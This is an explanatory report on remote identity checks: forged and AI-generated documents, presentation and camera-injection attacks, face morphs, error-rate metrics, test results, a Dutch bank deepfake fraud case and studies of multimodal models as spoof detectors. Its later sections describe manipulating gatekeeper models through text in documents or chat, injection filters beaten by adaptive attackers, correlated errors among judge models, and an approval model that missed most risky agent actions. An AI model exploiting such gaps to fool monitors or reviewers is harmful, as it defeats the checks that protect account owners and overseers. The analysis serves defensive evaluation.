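A bank that opens accounts online typically asks the applicant to photograph an identity document. Software finds the document in the picture, reads the text, extracts the portrait and checks for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video. Face-matching software compares this with the portrait, and liveness detection checks whether a living person was in front of the camera. Active liveness systems require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the selfie or video.

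The bank can also use risk signals that don't depend on what the pictures show, such as the applicant's location or how many applications have come from the same phone. A program combines all the results, then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to an employee.

| Attack | Where it enters | What can still be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or AI-generated document | Document photo | The selfie, if the document carries the attacker's own portrait |
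| Presentation attack | In front of the selfie camera | The document, if the attacker has stolen it |
| Camera injection | Between the camera and the service | The document, and even the video, if it is a stolen recording of the owner |
| Face morph | The application for the document, before the check begins | The document and the selfie |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, lists several kinds of document fraud in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024). Counterfeiting is making a fake document from scratch, forgery is altering a real one, and digital tampering is altering an image of a document. The list also includes expired and invalidated documents, which can pass any inspection of their appearance because the issuer made them.

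In a presentation attack, the camera films the fake, so the picture may contain traces such as screen glare or the edge of a sheet of paper. Camera injection avoids these traces because the prepared video never passes through the lens. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report by Entrust, which sells identity checks, points out that the video can be a genuine recording stolen from the account's owner rather than a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Software that looks for signs of AI generation then has nothing to find, so the service needs evidence about the phone and the session instead, such as whether the picture came from a real camera.

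A face morphing attack can begin years before the remote check, when someone applies for a passport with a photo that blends their own face with an accomplice's. If the passport office accepts the photo, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The accomplice can later pass the document check, the face match and the liveness test, even if all three work as designed. The passport office is best placed to prevent this, for example by taking the photo itself.

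### Two error rates and their average

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for systems that detect presentation attacks. Facephi, a company that makes such systems, explains them in terms of identity documents, but they apply to faces too. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system fails to detect. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents or faces that it wrongly rejects. Researchers often report the average of the two, the average classification error rate:

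ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2.

Suppose a liveness detector scores each selfie from 0 to 100, with higher scores for selfies that look more genuine. A laboratory tests it on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real people, with these invented results:

| Lowest score accepted | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Real people rejected (BPCER) | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) | 3.5% |
| 80 | 10 (1%) | 60 (6%) | 3.5% |

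The ACER is the same at both thresholds, but the choice between them matters a great deal to the operator. Take the earlier example of 100,000 recovery requests, 1,000 of them from impostors, and assume that every impostor uses a fake like those in the test. At the lower threshold, 60 impostors pass the liveness check and 990 account owners fail it. At the higher one, 10 impostors pass and 5,940 owners fail. The higher threshold turns away 99 more owners for each additional impostor it stops, which is worthwhile only if a takeover does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The ACER doesn't show whether this condition holds, because it weights both error rates equally, as if half of all applicants were attackers.

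An average over different kinds of fake can also hide a weakness. A detector that stops every printed photo and every replayed video but accepts 30 per cent of masks has an average APCER of 10 per cent if the laboratory tests all three equally. ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore has laboratories report the error rate separately for each kind of fake.

### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 30107 covers fakes that an attacker presents to a sensor. It specifies how laboratories should test a system and report the results, but it doesn't set a pass mark. It also leaves out camera injection, because the attacker presents nothing to the camera, so a product can have an excellent result under this standard without any test of its defences against injection. The European standards body CEN addressed this gap in 2024 with CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing whether systems can detect injected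 biometric data.

Another European body, ETSI, has revised its requirements for remote identity proofing to help services deal with deepfakes and injection attacks. Entrust expects the revision to become a key reference in Europe from August 2027.

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) set minimum standards for identity checks. Besides the limits on face-matching errors and presentation attacks described earlier, the current version adds controls against injection and forged media. It also requires identity services to manage fraud continuously. The guidelines define three levels of assurance for identity proofing, and the highest requires the applicant to appear in person, so a remote check can't meet it.

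### Results from American tests

NIST (2023) measured how well passive software detects presentation attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images. The test covered 82 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. One algorithm missed almost no printed photos or screen replays. The software and the fakes are more than three years old, though, and NIST didn't test complete products with special hardware.

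The US Department of Homeland Security has published newer results from its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), whose three parts covered face matching, document checks and liveness detection. The tests ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from Microblink, which sells document checks. For each measure, the department set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal".

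Face matching produced the best results. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met every threshold when they compared selfies with identity documents, and five also met the goals. Some of the others had trouble even cropping the portrait from the document.

Liveness detection was much less reliable. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active systems met the threshold for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. Just two of the 18 systems appear to have met every threshold. The passive one, from Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds on average. The active one, from Idemia Public Security, missed 3.3 per cent,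 rejected 4.8 per cent and took 23 seconds.

A third system stopped every attack but failed because it rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, above the limit of 5 per cent. Its ACER was about 3 per cent, better than the 4 per cent of the Idemia system that passed. A bank worried mainly about impostors might reasonably prefer this system.

The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met the thresholds for both false acceptance and false rejection. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 per cent, accepted 13.8 per cent of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of fakes, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document.

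These were American documents, and a system that struggles with them might do better with passports or European identity cards. A 2026 competition on detecting fake identity cards also produced high error rates. Incode, the winning company, reports an equal error rate of 8.42 per cent in the first part of the competition. At the equal-error setting, the best system accepted about one in twelve fakes and rejected about one in twelve genuine cards. The median for all teams was close to 24 per cent, and several teams were above 40. Researchers have also begun to test whether general multimodal models do better than these dedicated detectors.

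The rally's results suggest that services have their weakest protection where the attacker supplies a fake document with a matching selfie.

### What it means to pass

A system passes a laboratory test when one version of it, set at one threshold, stops enough of the laboratory's fakes. The result may no longer apply if the vendor updates the software or a customer lowers the threshold to reduce complaints.

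A detector that stops all 300 fakes in a test could still have a true error rate as high as 1 per cent for such fakes, since a detector that misses one in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping 300 in a row. The test also provides little evidence about kinds of fake that the laboratory didn't try, including any that criminals invent later.

A customer may not be able to find out how a particular product performed. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that the department kept the companies anonymous in an earlier round of these tests, and it did so again in the rally. The companies can identify themselves, but those with good results have more reason to. Paravision and Idemia both announced their results.

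An identity check can perform poorly overall even when each component performs well. Suppose the document check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of applicants, the face matcher 1 per cent and the liveness detector 5 per cent. If these errors are independent, the service turns away 10.7 per cent of its honest applicants. An attacker, however, may not have to beat all three components. Someone with a stolen passport, for example, may only have to beat the two face checks. Multiplying the three false acceptance rates can therefore understate the service's risk.

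### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO asked people opening an account remotely for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors told a court in Amsterdam in March that a man had repeatedly passed this check with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent a copy when asked.

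The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely. In June, the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a report in the newspaper De Stentor, puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than at the March hearing. Criminals used the accounts for, among other things, scams in which callers pretend to be from a bank's help desk. The court also ordered the man to pay the bank more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), about twice what prosecutors had requested.

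The bank discovered the fraud through a careless mistake in one application, which paired a woman's identity document with a man's selfie. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts, which the man had been opening for months. Checking each application separately can miss such a pattern, but comparing faces or devices across applications might reveal it.

It isn't clear which part of the check failed. iProov (2026), which sells liveness detection, notes that public reports don't specify whether the man uploaded the doctored selfies as files or injected them into the camera signal. It argues that liveness detection is designed to stop both methods. But the rally's results suggest that many liveness products might not have stopped the selfies, and a product tested only on presentation attacks might not have caught an injected image.

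The man may not have acted alone. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that police arrested a second suspect on 28 October on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect sentenced to two and a half years in June, so this is probably the same case.

### Fake documents from image generators

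The fraud at ABN AMRO relied on other people's documents, but image generators can now produce pictures of documents that never existed. AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated content, tested 16 image generators from 14 vendors. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that 69 of 75 attempts (92 per cent) produced fake passports, driving licences or identity cards, from 17 countries. None of the models refused every request, and some had weaker safeguards in the version for developers than in the consumer app.

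An attempt counted as a success if the document looked authentic to human reviewers. AI or Not didn't submit the pictures to an identity-checking service, so the 92 per cent doesn't measure how often such fakes would open an account. A service can also check whether the details match the issuer's records, or read a signed chip in the document, which a picture can't imitate. But a service that only judges how an uploaded photo looks, whether or not it uses a gatekeeper model, has little protection against a generator that makes realistic images.

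### Is identity fraud increasing?

Most figures on identity fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. Some numbers in Entrust's latest report, which covers September 2025 to August 2026, are less alarming than one might expect from a vendor. The company classed 2.5 per cent of the documents it checked as fraudulent, down from 3.1 per cent a year earlier and the lowest rate in the report's eight-year history.

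Entrust sees the fall as progress but says the remaining fraud has become more sophisticated. Crude fakes fell from 97.8 to 59.8 per cent of the total, while fakes of medium quality rose from about 2 to 39 per cent. A change that large in one year could partly reflect better detection or different criteria. The figures also include only the fraud that Entrust detected. If better fakes escape detection more often, the measured rate can fall while the number of successful frauds rises.

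Physical counterfeits made up 61.1 per cent of document fraud, and digital forgeries made up 28.4 per cent. Two years earlier, digital forgeries made up 57.5 per cent and physical counterfeits 32.3 per cent. It would therefore be premature for a service to prepare only for AI-generated files.

How fast injection attacks appear to be growing depends on the statistic used. Entrust reports that their volume grew by 224 per cent in a year but their rate by only 40 per cent. Both can be true if the company carried out about 2.3 times as many of the relevant checks as the year before. Most of the increase in volume would then come from the growth in checks. Entrust also detected 165 per cent more deepfakes. If the same growth in checks applies to them, the chance that any one check involved a deepfake rose by only about 15 per cent.

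The vendor iProov reports an even steeper rise in injection attacks on Apple's iOS devices, 741 per cent in a year, according to The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks*. That percentage depends heavily on the starting number, which may have been small. Still, two vendors with different customers and detection methods both report that injection is growing.

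Entrust also finds that fraud often happens after a customer has passed the first identity check. Among banks, takeovers of existing accounts made up 52 per cent of fraud and new accounts 48 per cent. Social engineering rose from 0.34 to 4.06 per cent of all reports in two years. When a criminal talks a real customer into helping, the face, the document and the camera may all be genuine. Entrust believes account recovery is often a business's weakest identity check, because companies design it for convenience.

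## Do multimodal models catch spoofs better than dedicated detectors?

Most liveness detectors in the American tests let through too many fakes, and most document checks did worse. Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures than any of these products do, so they might recognise a fake unlike any that a specialised detector was trained on. Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly with models that anyone can download.

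### Sixteen models, asked directly

*Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on four collections of presentation attacks and four of face morphs. The team showed each model one picture at a time and asked for a score between 0 (definitely an attack) and 1 (definitely genuine). They report the ACER, the average of the share of attacks accepted as genuine and the share of genuine pictures rejected as attacks, so a model that gave every picture the same score would get 50 per cent.

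On presentation attacks, the best model had an average ACER of 31.1 per cent. Several were close to 50, and one had 50.0 per cent on all eight collections. A good result on one collection was also a poor predictor of results on others. InternVL3-8B had an ACER of 9.2 per cent on one collection and 47.3 per cent on another, although both consist of printed photos and screen replays.

Morphs were easier to detect, and InternVL3-8B did best, with 19.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that general visual knowledge helps more with the marks left by blending two faces than with the traces of a replayed video. They also tested the models on single frames, so the models couldn't look for blinking or movement.

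### Five ways to use a model

Asking for a score was the first of five methods, each using more of the model's inner workings than the last. For the second, the researchers trained a small classifier on the probabilities the model assigned to 40 variants of "yes" and "no", rather than on its written answer. For the third, they fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, training it further on questions and answers about fakes. The fourth discards the language model and attaches a simple classifier to the vision encoder. The fifth does the same but also fine-tunes the encoder.

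| Method | ACER, presentation attacks | ACER, morphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a score | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| Classify the "yes" and "no" values | 31.0% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tune the language model | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Vision encoder only, unchanged | 24.4% | 5.0% |
| Vision encoder only, fine-tuned | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Best dedicated detector | 17.3% | 11.3% |

Each figure is from the best model for that method. The first figure is higher than 31.1 per cent mainly because this comparison includes tests in which researchers set the threshold on one collection and used it on another. Operators face the same problem because they must set a threshold before they know what attackers will submit.

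Without special training, the models were much worse than the best dedicated detectors. Fine-tuning put the best models ahead, narrowly on presentation attacks and clearly on morphs. However, only five of the 30 encoders tested beat the best dedicated detector on presentation attacks after fine-tuning, compared with 16 on morphs. The best dedicated detector on presentation attacks, FLIP-MCL, is itself adapted from the general encoder CLIP, so the comparison is partly between two ways of training the same kind of model.

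The fine-tuned language model's 2.9 per cent looks better than it should beside the encoders' figures, because the researchers trained the model on the more varied of two morph collections, while the encoders' figures average the results of training on each. Of the 30 encoders fine-tuned on the more varied collection alone, 19 had an ACER below 2.9 per cent, and the best reached 0.5 per cent. The language part of the model therefore seems to do little to help it spot fakes. It also slows the check from 2 milliseconds per picture to 515.

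Leaving out the language model also stops an attacker from using words to change the gatekeeper's verdict, because an encoder with a classifier attached doesn't process instructions or conversation. An adversarial image could still fool it, though.

Every kind of detector did much worse on unfamiliar material. The best fine-tuned encoder had an ACER of 0.4 per cent on the presentation attacks it had trained on and 19.8 per cent on other collections. FLIP-MCL went from 0.7 to 22.9 per cent, and an older dedicated detector, DeepPixBiS, from 3.4 to 43.1. It was also hard to predict which encoder would do well, as the best one before fine-tuning ranked 26th of 30 afterwards.

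The 16 language models had only 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better. The presentation attacks were mostly prints and replays, with no deepfakes. The morphs were digital files, but a passport office may scan a printed photo, which can blur the traces of morphing. Some test pictures are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Nobody tried to influence the models through language, such as a note in the picture or a story in a chat. The results therefore show only how well these models judge images, and a gatekeeper model that also reads an applicant's messages can fail in other ways.

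### A much better result on morphs

*Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Ivanovska and Štruc, 2026) reports that a model without special training beat the dedicated detectors. Ivanovska and Štruc tested 19 open models on nine kinds of morph and calculated a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B had an average equal error rate of 2.75 per cent, compared with 3.58 per cent for SelfMAD, the best dedicated detector. Ivanovska and Štruc helped to develop SelfMAD, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

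The same LLaVA model, also called LLaVA-NeXT, had an ACER of 31.9 per cent on morphs in the Idiap study. The gap comes partly from the different pictures and partly from asking for a written score instead of reading the probabilities. The equal error rate is also a more lenient measure, because researchers set the threshold using the test's correct answers. SelfMAD benefited too, with 3.58 per cent here and 11.3 per cent at Idiap. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tried Ivanovska and Štruc's method on four other models, the average errors were between 13 and 20 per cent, but they didn't try it on the model that had done best. The 2.75 per cent is also the lowest of 19 results, which averaged 19.5 per cent.

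An attacker can choose the kind of morph, so the worst result matters more than the average. InternVL3.5-8B had an equal error rate of 0.5 per cent on one kind and 74.5 per cent on another. A rate above 50 per cent means that the model tended to rate the morphs as more likely to be genuine than the real photos. To let through no more than 5 per cent of one recent kind of morph, even the winning model had to reject 37.8 per cent of genuine photos, about the same as SelfMAD.

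When Ivanovska and Štruc gave the models more detailed instructions, telling them which flaws to look for, most of the larger models improved but most of the small and medium-sized ones did worse.

### Specialised models, frontier models and new fakes

*FaceShield* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model specifically to detect fake faces, using about 55,000 question-and-answer dialogues that covered real faces and 11 kinds of fake, including masks, make-up and false eyes. The model also receives a processed copy of each picture that brings out texture and edges. Its average error on familiar collections was 0.5 per cent. When the researchers left one of three collections out of the training and tested on it, the error was 5.7 to 10.3 per cent, compared with 22.9 to 42.8 per cent for the best older detector in each test. That is a large improvement on unfamiliar collections,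 but the comparison didn't include FLIP-MCL.

*MS-MFAD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few published results for large commercial models. Yu works at Mashang Consumer Finance, a Chinese lender whose business depends on face checks. The table shows the share of fakes each model accepted, then the share of real faces it rejected.

| Model | Physical fakes | Deepfakes | New forgeries |
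|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% / 1.3% | 84.3% / 1.3% | 34.4% / 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 54.0% / 0.0% | 62.3% / 1.5% | 15.1% / 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% / 25.2% | 5.7% / 25.2% | 1.5% / 95.7% |
| Specialised model (7 billion parameters) | 7.2% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.4% | 61.8% / 10.0% |
| ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier | 15.1% / 19.8% | 0.0% / 19.8% | 17.4% / 73.8% |

On physical fakes, Claude and GPT-4o have almost the same average classification error rate (ACER), about 16 per cent, but Claude accepted more than four times as many fakes as GPT-4o, which rejected about 20 times as many real people as Claude. On the new forgeries, GPT-4o caught nearly every fake only because it rejected nearly everyone, including real people.

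The specialised model was excellent on the two collections related to its training data, but accepted 62 per cent of the new forgeries. Yu and colleagues defend this trade-off, arguing that financial companies face specific, known attacks and care most about stopping those without turning away customers. Their argument is less convincing because attackers can change their methods once the known ones stop working.

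These commercial models are no longer current. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. Newer models may detect more fakes, but an operator would need to test that, because detection did not improve steadily with size or price in the results above.

### Face matching

A model that detects fakes well may be unable to compare faces. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* asked LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which did so well on morphs in Ljubljana, to rate how similar two faces were. The model gave only two different scores, so it was excluded from the rest of the study.

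Their best model, FaceLLM-8B, which was trained specially on faces, had an equal error rate of 5.1 per cent on one collection but 29.5 per cent on another. The researchers think the number of pictures explains much of the difference, since the first collection has about 20 pictures or video frames per comparison set and the second has fewer than four. A recovery check often has only one selfie and one document photo, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. On the first collection, five of the eight usable models had their highest error rate for Caucasian faces, whereas dedicated systems have often done worst on darker-skinned people. An operator therefore can't assume that a fairness correction made for a dedicated matcher will suit a language model.

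*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on pairs drawn from 200,000, a combination of three models was more accurate than single models or dedicated face matchers. Two models each compared a pair of photos and wrote a score with a justification. The third read both answers, looked at the photos and gave the final score.

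The photos came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known public collection of mostly famous people, so the models may have learned some of the faces in training. The researchers also gave the models whole photos, rather than the small face crops given to the dedicated matchers, because earlier work had found that language models match faces better when they can see the surroundings. This is a security weakness, because an impostor can copy the owner's hairstyle, glasses and background more easily than the shape of their skull. The researchers told the models to ignore background and clothing, but the models may not have done so.

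General models still lag on less familiar body features. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse than specialised systems at identifying people by the lines on their foreheads.

### The two kinds of system compared

| | Conventional face or document check | Gatekeeper model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The document, the face and sometimes the camera signal | The same, plus any text in the document and their side of the chat |
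| Language channel | None that can change its task | Yes, in documents and conversation |
| Tunable score | Yes | Only if the operator can read the model's probabilities or gets fine enough written scores |
| Repeatability | The same software gives the same pictures the same score | Answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt |
| Transfer of attacks | A good fake may work on several products, but has to get past each sensor | Altered images often transfer between models, and anyone can copy wording that works |
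| Independent certification | Laboratories test against standards for presentation attacks and injection | The same tests can cover its image checks, but not instructions or persuasion |
| What a successful attack gains | One false result, such as "match" or "live" | Possibly the whole decision, and the use of any tools the model has |

An operator who runs an open model can reduce the variation between runs by turning off the random choice of words, as Estrada-Real and colleagues did. But the model can still be wrong, and repeatability can help an attacker, because an input that works once will work again.

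The last row matters most for how much damage one mistake can do. Suppose a service uses separate checks for the document, the face match and liveness, and each misses one attack in ten. If the errors are independent, an attacker beats all three once in a thousand attempts. But if one language model makes all three judgements, a single instruction that it follows can make it pass the attacker on all three, so the operator can no longer multiply the error rates.

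### Which lessons of biometric security carry over?

The clearest lesson from biometrics is that detectors fail on kinds of attack they weren't trained on. General models were expected to have less of this problem because their developers didn't train them on one laboratory's fakes. Fine-tuned general models did somewhat better than older detectors in several tests, but all of them had large gaps. Evaluations of language models therefore need to report errors separately for each kind of fake, as biometric evaluations do, and to separate false acceptances from false rejections.

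Multimodal models are also subject to the limits of image analysis. When an attacker injects a genuine recording, a more intelligent model has no better evidence than a simple one, and it can't easily correct a passport office's mistake in accepting a morphed photo.

Certification is harder to carry over to gatekeeper models. A laboratory can photograph 300 masks and measure how many a liveness detector accepts, and the result depends mainly on the masks, the camera and the software. A gatekeeper model might reject a mask on its own but accept it alongside a message that explains the strange lighting. The laboratory would have to test masks with such messages, and it can't list every possible message. Even a harmless edit to the operator's prompt could change the result, as it did in the morph study.

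Repairs also differ in how much they hinder attackers. When a vendor retrains its detector on a new kind of mask, the next attacker has to make a different one, while an attacker whose manipulative text stops working only has to reword it, which costs far less.

### Do explanations make a verdict more trustworthy?

A conventional matcher returns a number, while a language model can also explain why two faces appear to match. *VerLM* (2026), which introduces a model built to do this, argues that such explanations make bias easier to find and increase trust in the decisions. But more trust is an improvement only if the explanations are less convincing when the verdict is wrong. Otherwise, reading them doesn't help a reviewer tell mistakes from correct decisions.

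Ivanovska and Štruc's examples show how this can happen. Their best model described a genuine face as having symmetrical eyebrows and eyes of uniform size. It called one morph suspicious for not being symmetrical enough and another for being too symmetrical. All three verdicts were right, but although each explanation sounds reasonable alone, together they could justify either verdict for almost any face. Ivanovska and Štruc also found that the explanations agreed with the parts of the picture the model focused on, but they illustrate this with only three pictures.

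Larger studies often don't measure whether a model's explanations are true. Wang and colleagues scored FaceShield's explanations by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. Another language model had helped write those answers after the researchers gave it the type of face in each picture. A high score therefore shows that FaceShield learned to write similar text. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues evaluated only their models' decisions and warn that the explanations may contain invented details.

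Yu and colleagues asked practitioners to rate the explanations, which scored 4.57 out of 5 for readability and reliable evidence, yet the model accepted most of the new forgeries. The detailed ratings appear to come from a check of explanations written for the training data, so they don't show how convincing the model is when it's wrong, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

Models can also be accurate but explain their verdicts poorly. *Veritas* (2025), a study of another deepfake detector, describes a rival called FakeVLM that was highly accurate but explained most of its verdicts with the same vague sentence about inconsistent features. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reviews studies in which models found the right answer through irrelevant visual shortcuts, and others in which they confidently described things that weren't in the picture. Estrada-Real and colleagues report that when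 earlier researchers gave models the score and decision of a dedicated face matcher, the models became more accurate but still mentioned facial features that nobody could verify or that didn't exist.

Asking a model for its reasoning doesn't reliably improve its verdict either. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) found that telling models to reason step by step did not raise their scores on questions about faces. In the FaceShield study, the untrained model Bunny had an average error of 17.9 per cent when it only had to classify a face and 39.7 per cent when it also had to reason.

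Training on explanations may be more useful. Yu and colleagues compared a model trained on detailed reasoning with versions trained on many more short answers. Given one real face and one new forgery, the model trained on reasoning would rank them correctly about 67 per cent of the time, and the others between 51 and 59 per cent. This is a real gain, but the model is still far too weak for an identity check, and the gain doesn't mean that the reasons it writes are the ones it used.

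A fluent explanation can even make a second check less reliable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that a plausible explanation alone can mislead a multimodal judge. Explanations may sway people too. In the phone-permission study described earlier, participants who disagreed with a model and then read its reasons preferred the model's choice about half the time.

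An operator can get more from a model's explanation by checking each claim in it. A reviewer can easily compare "the licence expired in March" with a record, but "the noses have a similar shape" is hard to verify. The operator can also cover the feature given as the reason and run the model again. If a selfie was rejected because of a supposed reflection on the forehead, and the score stays the same with the forehead covered, the reflection probably wasn't the reason.

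## Do filters, second models and human reviewers make the decision safe?

Operators who can't make a gatekeeper model reliable often add other checks. An injection filter scans a document for hidden instructions before the model reads it. A second model may review the verdict, a limit may restrict repeated attempts, and a human reviewer may make the final decision. These checks add more protection when they fail on different cases from the model and when an attacker can learn little from each refusal.

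### Injection filters

An injection filter is usually a small language model trained on harmless texts and known attacks. It scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. This stops people who copy well-known wording, but not applicants who lie or submit an altered photo, because there is no injection to detect.

Some filters block a lot of harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested filters on ordinary outputs from the software tools that AI agents use. The share wrongly flagged ranged from zero to over 90 per cent. One widely available filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30 per cent of the tool outputs in one collection and 67 per cent in another. In the first collection, it would have stopped 69 per cent of the agents' tasks. A typical false alarm was a password confirmation, a kind of text that account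 recovery services handle routinely.

Operators have to test a filter on their own customers' documents, because its error rates can vary widely with the kind of text it screens. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine filters on long documents, using one kind of attack. On résumés, three filters flagged nearly everything, and two flagged nothing, so they raised no false alarms but missed every attack. Two others also raised no false alarms but missed 42 and 45 per cent of the attacks. The last two caught every attack but flagged 35 and 41 per cent of the harmless résumés. The one that flagged 41 per cent, Prompt Guard 2, had flagged at most 0.6 per cent of harmless tool outputs in the other study.

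Adjusting the threshold may not help. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), filters often gave very high scores to the harmless texts they blocked, so a threshold high enough to let those texts through would also let many attacks through.

Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested four filters with an automated attacker that used the filter's score on each attempt to improve the next. It got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time, and human contestants also found hundreds of successful attacks. A gatekeeper can make attacks harder by hiding its filter's scores, but if anyone can download the filter, the attacker can run a copy and read the scores there.

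Another approach is to remove suspicious passages and let the model read the rest. *MINE* (2026) tests one such method against an attack that the method's developers designed with full knowledge of how it works. The attack succeeded about 5 per cent of the time on one collection of documents and 23 per cent on another with longer documents. Other attackers may find weaknesses that the developers overlooked. The whole process took about half a second per document in the first collection and 0.8 seconds in the second. Removal suits a gatekeeper less well than an assistant that answers questions, because a hidden instruction in a passport image is a good reason to refuse the application, and a service that silently deletes the instruction loses that evidence.

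### A second model as judge

The benefit of a second check depends on what it does with the attacks that the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two checks each miss 5 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). But if the second check misses 80 per cent of the attacks that the first one misses, together they miss 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.8). Out of 1,000 attacks, the first check alone would let through 50, both checks would let through two or three if their errors were independent, and both would let through 40 in the second case.

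Testing the two checks separately won't reveal this problem. The second check can still have an overall miss rate of 5 per cent, because it may catch nearly everything the first one catches. The operator has to run both on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

Language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence. The usual formula is

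n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, about 51 in 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges also shared a particular bias. About half of these joint mistakes were reports of a contradiction that wasn't there.

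*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap in the errors of ten open models. Even when all ten agreed, their votes provided no more evidence than 3.51 independent judges would. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, even if it is more accurate or comes from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. This gap suggests that an operator gains more from a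 different kind of check than from another language model, although forecasting is a different task from checking a passport.

None of these four studies included an attacker, who would make the overlap worse by looking for inputs that fool both models. Images altered to fool one model often fool others, as earlier sections described, and the two commercial detectors in one of those tests failed on the same pictures. Choosing what the second model should read is also hard. If it reads the first model's reasons, a plausible explanation can mislead it. If it reads the applicant's documents instead, it also receives any instructions hidden in them.

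Coding agents provide some evidence about second models in practice. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent for its approval model on real traffic, alongside the 17 per cent miss rate reported earlier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the system missed 81 per cent of risky actions in 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. Many of these actions bypassed the approval model, so the figure partly measures gaps in what the model reviews and not only its judgement. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, while the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers were clear-cut.

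### Limits on attempts

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 tries has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of three tries reduces this to 14 per cent, so it is a useful safeguard that is also easy to add.

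The limit helps much less if it applies to each account separately and the attacker doesn't care which account they get. Someone who makes three tries on each of 1,000 accounts can expect to get into about 143 of them. To prevent this, the service also has to link the attempts, for example because they come from the same device or use the same face.

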